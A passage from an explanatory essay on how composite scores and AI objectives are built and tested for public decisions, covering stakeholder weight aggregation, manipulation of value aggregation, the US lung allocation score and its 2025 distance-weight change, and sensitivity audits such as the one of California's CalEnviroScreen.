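| Steady (0.55, 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the office averages the two groups' weights, the steady plan comes last and the office picks arbitrarily between two plans, each of which one group will dislike. If it instead scores each plan with both sets of weights, it can choose the plan whose lower score is highest, which is the steady plan.

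That rule isn't always better, because adding one extreme set of weights can change the result, which gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. A more cautious approach is to let the system act when all the sets of weights favour the same plan, and send the case to an official when they don't. If most cases are contested, the agency doesn't yet have an objective to automate. For routine decisions with little at stake, an average is simpler and probably good enough.

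### Who can steer the result

Every procedure described here can be manipulated. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks for weaknesses as a security tester would. Any system that follows society's values depends on three decisions: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Designers can include only their allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander the groups. After the design is fixed, others can discourage opponents from taking part or change what people believe. His most extreme example is a state that kills its rivals so that a powerful AI system will adopt the survivors' values.

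A benefits agency faces milder versions of this problem. If it surveys current claimants, it misses the people who gave up on applying, who would have put the most weight on help with applications. WeBuildAI had a similar gap because the people who eat the donated food did not take part. The researchers had no contact details for them and relied on staff at recipient organisations to speak for them. All but one of the participants were white.

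How votes are weighted matters as much as who takes part. WeBuildAI's participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member's model had about eight times the influence of a donor's. Participants favoured staff mainly because staff know the whole operation, and the donors agreed. But an agency could set the same shares to get the outcome it wanted and still call the result participatory.

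Participants can also misstate their views. Baum cites results from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically under common conditions. Averages are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose nine people want accuracy to have between 30% and 50% of the weight in a two-indicator score, with an average of 40%, and a tenth wants 60%. If the tenth person answers honestly, the overall average is 42%, but claiming 100% raises it to 46%. Exaggerating would not change the median, because 60% and 100% are both above the two middle answers. This protection weakens with three or more indicators, since the separate medians may not add up to 100% and someone has to rescale them.

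Baum rejects doing nothing about attempts to influence the vote. He argues that deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate requires an ethical standard from outside the vote, because the choice of voters and method determines the result. He also suggests combining social choice with other ethical principles to limit the damage a manipulated vote can do. Few AI systems yet use aggregated values outside research, so most of his evidence comes from elections and political history. These cases are similar enough to apply to a public agency, which has similar reasons to want a convenient answer.

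An agency can publish the list of participants, the wording of the questions and the rule for combining answers before it sees any weights. An outside body can recruit a random sample that includes people who dropped out or were refused. Analysts can recompute the weights under another voting rule and report whether the system's decisions change. Legal rights should stay outside the exercise as constraints, so that a majority of participants cannot trade them away.

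## A worked public case: the composite score that allocates donor lungs and kidneys in the United States

Since March 2023, a composite score has set the order in which patients in the United States receive offers of donor lungs. Public records cover its weights, its results and a long dispute over one revision. A computer ranks the candidates with a fixed formula, not an AI system, and staff make the offers. But researchers did use an optimiser to search for a similar formula for kidneys, and the organisations that carry out lung allocation sometimes depart from the score's ranking.

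### From categories to points

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules. Its members include the transplant hospitals and the procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. A committee for each organ drafts the policy, OPTN's Board of Directors votes on it, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Federal rules limit their choices, including one that requires a candidate's place of residence or registration to affect access as little as possible.

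The older policies sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. A candidate just outside the circle could lose an organ to a healthier one just inside it. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023) describes the decision in 2018 to replace these classes with a points system called continuous distribution, in which every relevant characteristic adds to a single score. The Board approved the concept that December, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, and lungs went first, on 9 March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights:

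| Component | What earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Poor chances of surviving a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Good chances of surviving five years after one | 25 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, immune sensitivity or height that rules out many donors | 15 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 points) or having donated an organ (5 points) | 25 |
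| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 |

A rating scale converts each characteristic into a fraction of the available points, and the score is the weighted sum of these fractions. A candidate's score changes with every donor because distance and compatibility change.

Being a child was worth 20 points, twice the most that a short distance could add. Urgency and expected outcome carried the same weight, so a candidate who scored a tenth of the scale lower on urgency could make up for it by scoring a tenth higher on outcome. The rating scales determine how many months of life a tenth represents.

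### Asking the transplant community about kidneys

For kidneys, OPTN began with a public exercise using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the method of pairwise comparisons described in the previous section. It ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022 and drew 431 participants. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65% of them worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the general public.

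Participants compared eight attributes, which make 28 pairs: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, difficulty of matching, being under 18, having donated an organ, needing a kidney after a liver transplant, waiting time and closeness to the donor. Medical urgency ranked first and closeness last. Participants also preferred a child or a very hard-to-match candidate to one whose expected lifespan suited an especially durable kidney.

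OPTN partly avoided AHP's problem with unstated ranges by describing a patient to represent each attribute. The patient for waiting time had waited 10 to 15 years, and the patient for urgency had no remaining way to receive dialysis. Four days after the exercise opened, staff clarified that the nearby candidate was being compared with one so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. This defined both ends of the distance scale, but the comparison patient's position on the other attributes remained vague.

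The results also depended on how OPTN combined participants' ratings. A plain average mostly reflected the views of hospital staff, so Larkin also reported a version that gave six groups equal weight. In that version the general public, about four people, had as much influence as some 280 hospital professionals. Neither version represents the country, and the report warned the kidney committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll. The committee also had its own ratings and could still choose the score's weights.

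### Searching 50,000 kidney policies

The committee used the feedback to draft its first weights. In spring 2022 it sent them for simulation to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the network's data. A simulator replays a period of organ offers under a proposed formula and estimates who would have received a transplant. The existing simulator took more than six hours to simulate a year, so a committee could compare only a few options.

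Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, describe a new algorithm that runs the same simulation model in about 15 seconds. They report results from 50,000 simulated policies. The old simulator would have taken more than 34 years to run these one after another, and the new one about nine days. The team then used multi-objective optimisation to search for efficient policies, and highlighted four that balanced the objectives differently. Committee members could explore the results and run their own optimisations on an interactive website. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* presents a similar combination of machine learning, simulation and optimisation as a way to show policymakers the trade-offs.

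This reversed the role of the weights. In the AHP exercise people stated how much each attribute should count, and the consequences came later. With the optimiser, the committee described the results it wanted and the search returned weights that would produce them. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists the objectives for all ten attributes. They included:

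- keeping a high priority for medically urgent patients, children and previous donors
- giving the longest-lasting kidneys to the patients likely to live longest
- equalising access across levels of immune sensitivity, while maximising it for the most sensitised patients
- avoiding any loss of access for patients with blood types O and B
- shortening travel, especially for kidneys unlikely to last long.

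People therefore still made most of the value judgements, choosing the attributes, the rating scales, the objectives and the policies to model further. At least half the attributes had an objective defined by present practice, such as keeping priority "similar to current policy". This is a sensible way to avoid sudden harm, but it carries old priorities into the new formula without anyone having to defend them again.

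The distance scale also carries over features of the existing policy. In the committee's draft, a candidate gets full points within 50 nautical miles of the donor hospital, 85% at 250 miles and 25% at 500, after which the points decline slowly to zero at 5,181. The slope changes at 250 and 500 miles because the existing policy uses circles at those distances. A candidate loses 60% of the full points between 250 and 500 miles, but only 25% over the next 4,681.

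The committee also considered adjusting the formula depending on the kidney offered. Kidneys with a short expected life rarely suit children or previous donors, so a "donor modifier" could remove those patients' priority for these kidneys. Offers would then reach likely recipients sooner.

In September 2023, after much of this work, the Board added the goals of reducing the number of unused kidneys and the number allocated outside the official order. It also asked the committee to consider a faster route for organs at risk of going unused. The simulator did not model whether a kidney would go unused. SRTR tested nine versions that did and picked one that reproduced past patterns well, although it slightly underestimated non-use. None could reliably simulate how long kidneys spend chilled and without a blood supply, and kidneys are less likely to be accepted as that time grows. An optimiser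 can balance only the outcomes its simulator represents. For the pancreas, OPTN reports that every version reproduced the historical data poorly, and that committee turned to alternatives to simulation.

In early 2025 the kidney committee was still planning further optimisation with its partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By November 2025 the Board was discussing how to resume developing continuous distribution for organs other than lungs. Kidneys therefore still appear to be allocated under the older classes, and no composite score of this kind has yet been used to allocate one.

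### What happened after the lung score took effect

The early results for lungs were good. OPTN's one-year report (2024) compares the twelve months before and after the change:

| Per 100 patient-years on the waiting list | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 281 | 327 |
| Deaths, or removals because the patient was too sick | 24 | 17 |

The transplant rate rose by 16%, and deaths and removals fell by 29%. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the early studies, found no loss of short-term survival after transplants. HealthDay reports that Cho and colleagues analyzed 6,878 candidates and found that women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 0.68 to 0.84 times men's.

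It is less certain how much of this the score caused, because the report compares one year with the next and has no group that stayed under the old rules. SRTR's report on 2024 also describes a significant expansion in the donor supply, which would have raised transplant rates under almost any formula. Still, deaths fell enough that anyone who thinks the new order made patients worse off overall has the burden of proof.

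The new score did initially reduce access for candidates with blood type O, which its designers had not foreseen. These candidates can accept organs only from type O donors, whose organs can go to patients of any blood type. The old classes separated candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's from those whose type was merely compatible, and the new score replaced that boundary with a modest number of points. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* records that OPTN changed the blood-type rating scale on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch.

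The correction didn't close the gap. OPTN's May 2025 minutes of the two-year review report that about 14.5% of type O donor organs went to recipients with other blood types, and that the presenter saw room to improve type O patients' access. The old boundary had worked like a constraint, and converting it into points let a competing candidate's advantages on other factors outweigh it.

### Lungs allocated out of sequence

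The score produces a ranked list for each donor, but the procurement organisation's staff have to work through it. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* explains that giving an organ to someone outside the official order generally breaks policy, and that patients lose an organ to which they had matched. HRSA told the lung committee that about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

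HRSA thought continuous distribution had made the lists harder to work through. According to OPTN's minutes of 30 October 2025, the median number of different transplant programmes in the first 25 places on a list rose from roughly 8 to 15 after the change, and out-of-sequence allocation was more common when that number was high. HRSA also argued that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new policy had altered allocation most, and less in the West.

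The committee heard evidence that did not fit this explanation well. Most of the departures happened early in the list, before staff had contacted many programmes. The median time between the first and last electronic notifications was shorter than before the reform. A small number of procurement organisations accounted for most cases, which suggests that local practice mattered. An HRSA representative called the early departures a possible "learned behavior", and another suggested that staff might be steering lungs to programmes likely to accept them.

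The first candidate's hospital has an hour to reply to an offer, and each later candidate adds 30 minutes, even if several are at the same hospital. A representative of the procurement organisations said that reaching the twentieth candidate can take more than 11 hours. Since the delay depends on the number of candidates, reducing the number of hospitals would do little to shorten it. Some members preferred to make offers in batches. Others pointed out that hospitals sometimes decline at the last minute, and that strictly following the list to find the next recipient could then waste the lung.

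These responses are outside the formula. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is a game in which hospitals, procurement organisations, clinicians and patients react to the policy, and that designers often overlook this. HRSA raised a related objection, that the lung simulations might not represent the actual system, where organs were not always allocated according to the policy. This objection applies to simulations of any formula, including the one HRSA wanted.

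### The emergency change of November 2025

On 16 October 2025 the Board asked the lung committee to consider giving distance a different role in the score. The first simulations kept the distance scales but raised the weight on placement efficiency and cut the other weights in proportion. Under this change, lungs would travel less, but waiting-list deaths would probably rise and candidates with blood type O would have worse access. The committee opposed any change expected to increase waiting-list deaths. It asked OPTN to speed up efficiency measures that the Board had already approved, such as better filters for unsuitable offers, and to examine the procurement organisations that departed most often from the ranked order of candidates.

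According to OPTN's minutes of 13 November 2025, an HRSA representative explained at the next meeting that the purpose was to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act, the law that governs the system, and that further adjustments could follow. The committee then looked at three new distance scales, according to OPTN's minutes of 17 November 2025. In the simulations, each scale shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles.

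| Distance scale | Efficiency weight | Programmes in the first 25 places (from 16) | Waiting-list deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| 2. Points fall to 25% over the same distance | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3. Full points up to 100 miles, then as scale 2 | 10% | 15 | Start to rise |

Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and monitor the situation. When the vice chair asked for a fallback in case the Board insisted on acting, nine chose the second scale with a weight of 15%, and three abstained.

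On 20 November the Board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15%, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting (2025). The implemented policy took the extra five points from the other components by multiplying each by 85/90, and replaced the two distance scales with one. It also reduced the points that children under 12 receive for waiting-list survival and post-transplant outcome.

The proportional cut lowered the other four components relative to distance, though it can seem neutral because it preserved every trade-off among them. The full distance scale used to be worth 40% of the full urgency scale and is now worth about 64%. The trade-off rate therefore rose by 59%, from what the announcement described as a five-point change. A child's priority fell from twice the maximum distance points to about 1.3 times.

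### Two candidates under the old and new weights

Two invented candidates illustrate how this can affect an organ offer. Candidate A is close to the donor hospital, while candidate B is much further away, sicker and slightly harder to match. The last two columns give the fraction of available points each candidate receives.

| Component | Old weight | New weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
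| Post-transplant outcome | 25 | 23.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Under the old weights,

A = 7.5 + 15 + 1.5 + 0 + 9 = 33.0

B = 15 + 13.75 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 33.75,

so B gets the first offer. Under the new weights A has about 36.2 points and B about 33.0, and the order reverses. Neither patient's health or distance has changed. The switch happens when the efficiency weight reaches about 11%, so for this pair a rise of one point would have been enough.

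The calculation holds the fractions fixed, but the real change also replaced the distance scale. With the new weights, B would regain first place only if the new scale narrowed the difference between their efficiency fractions from 0.70 to less than 0.49. The new scale would more likely widen that difference for a very distant candidate, because the scale the committee had preferred drops more steeply beyond 400 miles.

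At the committee's meeting on 13 November, one person proposed taking the points only from post-transplant outcome, which would probably not have affected deaths before a transplant. In this example, A would then score 34.5 and B 32.0, so A would still rank ahead of B, but by a smaller margin.

Reversals of this kind may be common. Respiratory Therapy reports a modelling study in which 23.9% of the top-ten candidates under the old score dropped out of the top ten under the amended one. Candidates whose biology makes matching difficult, including those with blood type O, lost the most priority. The study measured positions on simulated lists, and a lower position doesn't always prevent a patient from getting a transplant.

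### The arguments and the pending decision

Besides travel, HRSA's representatives cited the need for orderly and rational allocation. They said that departures from the list had affected about 90% of waiting patients across all organs and exposed the network to legal liability, which diverted money from patients. HRSA considered the estimated effect on deaths small and uncertain, and argued that the points system allowed quick corrections. OPTN expected the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but conceded that it would not eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

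By the time of the vote, though, the practice was already declining. According to the Board's summary, lung departures were approaching their level before continuous distribution. Board members worried that the improvement might last only while people were watching. That concern is reasonable and is the best argument for acting anyway, but the argument would have been stronger with evidence that the new weight addresses the cause. In the simulations, the number of programmes in the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, reversing only about a quarter of the increase since 2023.

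The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026), a professional society, argued against the change. It noted that departures had also increased for livers and kidneys after policy changes widened the sharing of those organs, without any composite score. It objected that OPTN had put the change into effect before completing modelling that the lung committee had requested, and that nobody had shown that there was an emergency. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the decision went ahead without clear public communication or patient involvement. The Board acknowledges in its summary that short candidates remained particularly sensitive to the change. These candidates already receive fewer transplants, and most of those affected are women, whose access had been improving.

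The objectors have the better evidence on whether the change was needed. Harm from the change is harder to establish. An SRTR representative warned that deaths on the lung waiting list are too few for a small change to show up quickly, and that patients might instead reach transplantation in worse condition, which the death rate would not measure. HRSA thought two months of data would show whether compliance had improved. But departures were already falling before the new weights, so a further fall would not show that the weights had caused it.

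The revised score took months to reach practice. The network's Executive Committee was still reviewing progress on it in February 2026, according to OPTN's summary of that meeting (2026). OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that every lung candidate's score has since changed. Public comment followed from 20 May to 3 July, according to OPTN's Board summary of May 2026. In early June a Board member asked for out-of-sequence figures by organ to help judge the emergency change, but staff were still building the dashboard for them, according to OPTN's summary of 5 June 2026.

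The Board does not appear to have announced a final decision by early December 2026. Under its resolution, the emergency weights expire twelve months after their effective date unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them first. If that period began when the new scores came into use, the weights would expire in 2027.

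## Testing how much decisions depend on the builder's choices

In the lung example, raising the weight on distance from 10% to about 11% reversed the order of two candidates. Every composite score involves many choices like this weight, and before using the score, an agency can test how many decisions depend on them.

### Recomputing the decisions

In what statisticians call uncertainty analysis, the analyst lists the options that a competent builder could defend for each step in building the score, such as two sets of goalposts, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean. A program picks one option at random for every step, recomputes the score, records who would be served or funded, and repeats this thousands of times. Random draws save time because the combinations multiply quickly (ten steps with three options each give 59,049). An agency should look first at how often each case gets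 a different decision, since a change in score that alters no decision is harmless.

The draws can also cover a continuous range of weights. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Global AI Index, the media company Tortoise's ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity. It replaces Tortoise's fixed weights with random ones and calculates the probability that each country takes each rank. A housing office could likewise report that a family reaches the top hundred in 70% of the draws.

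Sensitivity analysis then attributes the variation to the individual choices. The usual measure for choice i is

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y),

where y is the result, xᵢ is the option picked at step i, E(y | xᵢ) is the average result over all runs that used that option, and V is the variance. Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the builder settled choice i and left the others open.

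Suppose an agency rewards the better of two offices. Office A takes 10 days to decide a claim and gets 8% of decisions wrong, while office B takes 24 days and gets 4% wrong. Speed and accuracy have equal weights, and a wait of 40 days scores 0. The builder has not yet decided which error rate should score 0 or which mean to use. The table shows A's lead over B.

| Error rate that scores 0 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
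|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.075 | +0.105 |
| 10% | −0.025 | −0.103 |

Averaged over the two means, A leads by 0.090 with the first goalpost and trails by 0.064 with the second. The variance of those two averages is 87% of the variance of all four results, so the goalpost has an S of 87%. The type of mean has an S of only 2%, so the choice of goalpost affects the reward far more. The other 11% is an interaction between the two choices, because the goalpost matters more under the geometric mean.

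The share of runs in which A wins depends on which alternatives the analyst lists, so it is not the probability that A deserves to win. An analyst who lists only mild alternatives will find that almost any score is stable. The agency should therefore fix the list before anyone sees the results and include options that its critics propose.

### Effective importance

The same formula measures an indicator's effective importance, which is how much it contributes to differences in the score. Paruolo and colleagues apply it to variation between countries or universities instead of between runs, with y as the score and xᵢ as one of its indicators. Sᵢ is then the expected reduction in the variance of the score if that indicator could be held fixed. If the relationship between the score and the indicator is linear, Sᵢ equals their squared correlation.

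For uncorrelated indicators in a weighted sum, the measure is

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …),

where σᵢ is the indicator's standard deviation after normalisation. Take two indicators with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The weights cancel out, so the first accounts for 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the variance and the second for 90%. Anyone who read "50% each" in the documentation would be badly wrong about which indicator separates the good offices from the bad ones.

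Correlation has a similar effect. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, which all have the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, S is 66% for teaching, 66% for administration and 23% for publications. These figures add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators share some of their influence.

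They applied the measure to six published indices. For each index, the table compares the two components with the largest gap between stated and actual influence. The stated ratio is the first component's weight divided by the second's, and the actual ratio is the first component's S value divided by the second's.

| Index | Components compared | Stated ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2010 | Life expectancy and income | 1 | 0.93 |
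| Index of African Governance | Human development and rule of law | 1 | 0.66 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance per staff member and articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions and academics' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| HDI, 2009 | School enrolment and income | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable world" and "sustainable use of resources" | 1 | 0.09 |

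In the 2009 HDI, enrolment had a third of income's weight but nearly the same influence. Countries that did well on one indicator tended to do well on all four, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components were negatively correlated, and one with two-sevenths of the total weight had almost no influence on the ranking.

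A builder can try to close the gap by calculating the weights from the influence each indicator should have. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give each indicator half of the variance. Paruolo and colleagues derive a general solution for the linear case and show that it is unique, so if it contains a negative weight, no set of positive weights will work. Of the five indices they tried, four would each need at least one negative weight. The exception, the Sustainable Society Index, would need a weight of 0.41 on "sustainable world" and 0.16 on "sustainable use of resources" to make the two equally influential.

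This correction makes sense for a league table, whose readers want to know what separates one university from another, but it is usually a mistake in an AI system's objective. The corrected weights make a point of "sustainable world" worth about 2.6 points of "sustainable use of resources", although the index's builders had declared them equally important. An optimiser acts on these trade-off rates, and how much countries differed in the past is no reason to change them. If every benefits office already makes few errors, accuracy will have little effective importance in the ranking, but an error still harms a claimant as much as before. Effective importance is useful for checking a score that ranks or allocates. For an objective, the agency should keep the trade-off rates that people chose and test what the system does with them.

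### How California scores its neighbourhoods

California's environmental screening tool, CalEnviroScreen, helps determine where billions of dollars go. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) builds the score, and its parent body, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), uses it to designate "disadvantaged communities". These are mainly the 25% of census tracts (usually 2,500 to 8,000 residents each) with the highest scores. State law reserves at least a quarter of the money from California's greenhouse gas auctions for these communities. Similar tools are spreading. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) counted more than 35 across the United States by summer 2023 and warned that their results can vary significantly.

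The score converts each of 23 indicators into a percentile rank among the state's tracts and averages the ranks within four components. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, work through a tract in Parlier, near Fresno:

| Component | Number of indicators | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to pollution | 8 | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects, such as nearby waste sites | 6 | 40.96 |
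| Sensitive populations, such as people with asthma | 4 | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors, such as poverty | 5 | 81.27 |

Environmental effects get half the weight of exposure, so the tract's pollution burden is (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) / 1.5 = 56.70. Its population score is the plain average of the last two components, 84.91. OEHHA divides each figure by the highest in the state, multiplies the result by 10, and gets 6.88 and 8.78. The final score is their product, 60.4, which puts the tract in the top 5%.

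OEHHA multiplies the two halves because research suggests that poverty and ill health amplify the harm from pollution. One study that August and colleagues cite found that the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger among women in poorer neighbourhoods. Because the halves are multiplied, dividing each by its state maximum scales every tract's score by the same constant and cannot change the ranking, although August and colleagues write that it makes the two halves contribute equally.

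### The audit of CalEnviroScreen

OEHHA publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can rebuild the score. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt version 4.0, which had 21 indicators and covered 8,035 tracts, and reproduced every designation. They then computed all eight combinations of three choices: whether to replace percentile ranks with z-scores, whether to average the two halves of the score instead of multiplying them, and whether to add survey data on asthma, heart disease, chronic lung disease, kidney disease and cancer. The table gives the share of all tracts whose designation differs from the official one.

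| Scale and health indicators | Halves multiplied | Halves averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles, official health indicators | 0 (official score) | 1.4% |
| Percentiles, added health indicators | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| z-scores, official health indicators | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| z-scores, added health indicators | 7.9% | 9.8% |

About 1,300 tracts (16.1%) change designation under at least one of the alternatives, a large share given that only 25% of tracts qualify. No single alternative changes more than 9.8%. There is no true list to compare with, so the 16.1% is not a measure of OEHHA's error. The choice between multiplying and averaging has the most elaborate scientific justification but the least effect when changed alone.

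The scale matters more because percentile ranks discard the size of differences. For a typical indicator, the 60th and 80th percentiles are 0.6 standard deviations apart and the 80th and 99th are 2.6 apart, yet the two gaps count almost equally in the score. A tract with extreme pollution therefore scores only a little higher than one with fairly high pollution. August and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they want to find places with many burdens rather than a few extreme ones, and they doubt that the raw data are accurate enough to measure magnitude. Keeping and discarding magnitude are both reasonable, so the test should include both options.

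Huynh and colleagues estimate that a tract at the 75th percentile, the cut-off for designation, can move by 44 percentile ranks between versions of the index, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The most burdened tracts are therefore fairly secure, but the choice of method heavily affects which tracts near the cut-off qualify for money.

To estimate how much funding designation brings, the researchers compared tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, using funding from 2017 to 2021 and scores from version 3.0. These tracts should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in funding at the cut-off is probably due to designation. They found an increase of 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%), which comes to US$2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 designated tracts. Other statistical methods and selections of projects gave increases of 79% to 168%, so designation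 clearly matters. The dollar total is less certain, because it assumes that tracts far above the cut-off gain in the same proportion as those near it. Some records also named only a legislative district, so the researchers had to divide that money among tracts themselves.

### Who gains, and who could steer the result

Changing the method moves money between groups that all have a claim to it. Huynh and colleagues built one alternative that combines z-scores, averaging and the added health data. It designates more tracts where many people of colour live in poverty, but fewer tracts with large populations of people of colour overall. Adding illnesses such as cancer and kidney disease broadens the health measure but gives less weight to low birth weight, which affects Black infants disproportionately, so tracts with large Black populations lose designations.

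The official method may disadvantage immigrants because it measures breathing problems by emergency visits for asthma. Some immigrant groups use emergency rooms less or come from countries where asthma is rarer. When the researchers used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents qualified.

The audit also tested how far a builder could deliberately skew the results. The researchers ran an optimiser that searched for the combination of scale, type of mean, health indicators and weights that most helped or hurt one political party, judged by who represented each tract in the state assembly. The optimiser could raise the number of designated tracts represented by that party by 39% or cut it by 34%. A builder could defend most of these choices individually, since each has precedents. The weights are harder to defend, because the search allowed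 any value from 0.1 to 0.9, and people would question a ninefold difference between two indicators. Nobody has shown that anyone at OEHHA did this. The result is mainly a reason to make builders justify their choices before they know who benefits.

### OEHHA's response and version 5.0

In version 5.0, which OEHHA released in July 2026, August and colleagues acknowledge that the simple method makes the score sensitive to how builders aggregate data and which indicators they use, and that critics fear unfair exclusions and political manipulation. They respond that public input, transparency and reproducibility guard against misuse. This addresses manipulation better than sensitivity, since the audit was possible only because of that openness, but an open process still ends with one version of the score and one cut-off.

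The new version adds indicators for diabetes and for small sources of toxic air pollution, such as petrol stations and oil wells. It also uses newer data and the 2020 census boundaries, which raise the number of tracts to 9,106. The scoring method is the same. Several commenters asked for different weights, but OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) calls major structural changes "not feasible" for this version and postpones them to the next. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, an OEHHA manager said that about 80% of designated communities were unchanged in the draft.

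The public comments did catch errors. In the Hunters Point area of San Francisco, the draft had left out some diesel emissions and a hazardous waste site whose address was wrong. OEHHA corrected both. It also found that 183 tracts had moved by more than 30 percentile points since version 4.0, and it now marks sharp changes on the public map.

Smaller corrections can matter too. CalMatters (2026) reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the draft but not in the final version. State officials said newer data and corrections had slightly changed scores across the state.

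Huynh told the same outlet that composite indicators are exploratory tools and that nobody is supposed to base decisions on them. That position goes further than the audit, which recommended combining several versions of the score rather than abandoning it. A state with limited money has to rank places somehow, and an unwritten ranking would be harder to audit.

CalEPA has in effect adopted part of the audit's remedy. Its preliminary designation, described in *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026), keeps every tract that qualified in 2022 and adds those that qualify under the new version. Huynh and colleagues had calculated that an earlier combination of two versions reduced the score's sensitivity by 41%, and that adding their own alternative as a third would reduce it by 71%. The drawbacks are that more tracts share the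 same reserved money and that residents may find several scores harder to follow than one.

### Why a stable ranking does not show a stable optimum

August and colleagues warn against using CalEnviroScreen to assess the effects of a proposed action or to predict changes, but an AI system that maximised or minimised the score would constantly do both.

Like the earlier comparison of 17 formulas, sensitivity tests and the CalEnviroScreen audit cover only existing cases, while an optimiser searches for new ones. A ranking of existing cases can therefore stay the same under every change of method while the best plan changes completely. This is an inference from how optimisers work, and neither Paruolo and colleagues nor Huynh and colleagues tested it.

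Suppose four benefits offices score (0.30, 0.35), (0.45, 0.40), (0.50, 0.55) and (0.65, 0.60) for speed and accuracy. Each office beats the one before it on both indicators, so every formula that rewards both will rank them in the same order. A sensitivity test would find the score perfectly stable. Now an AI system may choose among three new plans:

| Plan (speed, accuracy) | Weighted sum, 60% speed | Weighted sum, 40% speed | Geometric mean, equal weights |
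|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first (0.95, 0.30) | **0.69** | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Balanced (0.70, 0.65) | 0.68 | 0.67 | **0.67** |
| Accuracy first (0.35, 0.95) | 0.59 | **0.71** | 0.58 |

A different plan scores best under each formula. Comparing the existing offices did not reveal this because speed and accuracy rose together among them, as health, schooling and income did among the countries in the 2009 HDI. Weights that hardly affect such a ranking determine which plan is chosen once a system can raise one indicator without the other. In the earlier budget-share example, a small change in weights likewise moved all the money. Conversely, a ranking may shift with every choice of method while one plan remains the best under all of them.

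To test how much the optimum depends on the specification, the agency has to rerun the optimiser under each specification on the same defensible list and compare the actions it chooses. It should compare them in natural units, such as days of waiting and wrongful refusals, because two plans with nearly equal scores can treat claimants very differently. It then scores each chosen plan under all the other specifications. In the table, the balanced plan is never more than 0.04 below the best, while the speed-first plan falls short by up to 0.15 and the accuracy-first plan by up to 0.10. This gives an agency that cannot settle on a formula a good reason to choose the balanced plan.

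This test takes more computation than recalculating a ranking, because a system that learns by trial and error may need a new training run for each specification. The agency might therefore begin with the few specifications that differ most in their trade-off rates. The test also cannot reveal a fault that all the specifications share. If none of them includes help for people who struggle to apply, the optimiser may cut that help in every plan it chooses, and comparing the plans will not reveal the loss.

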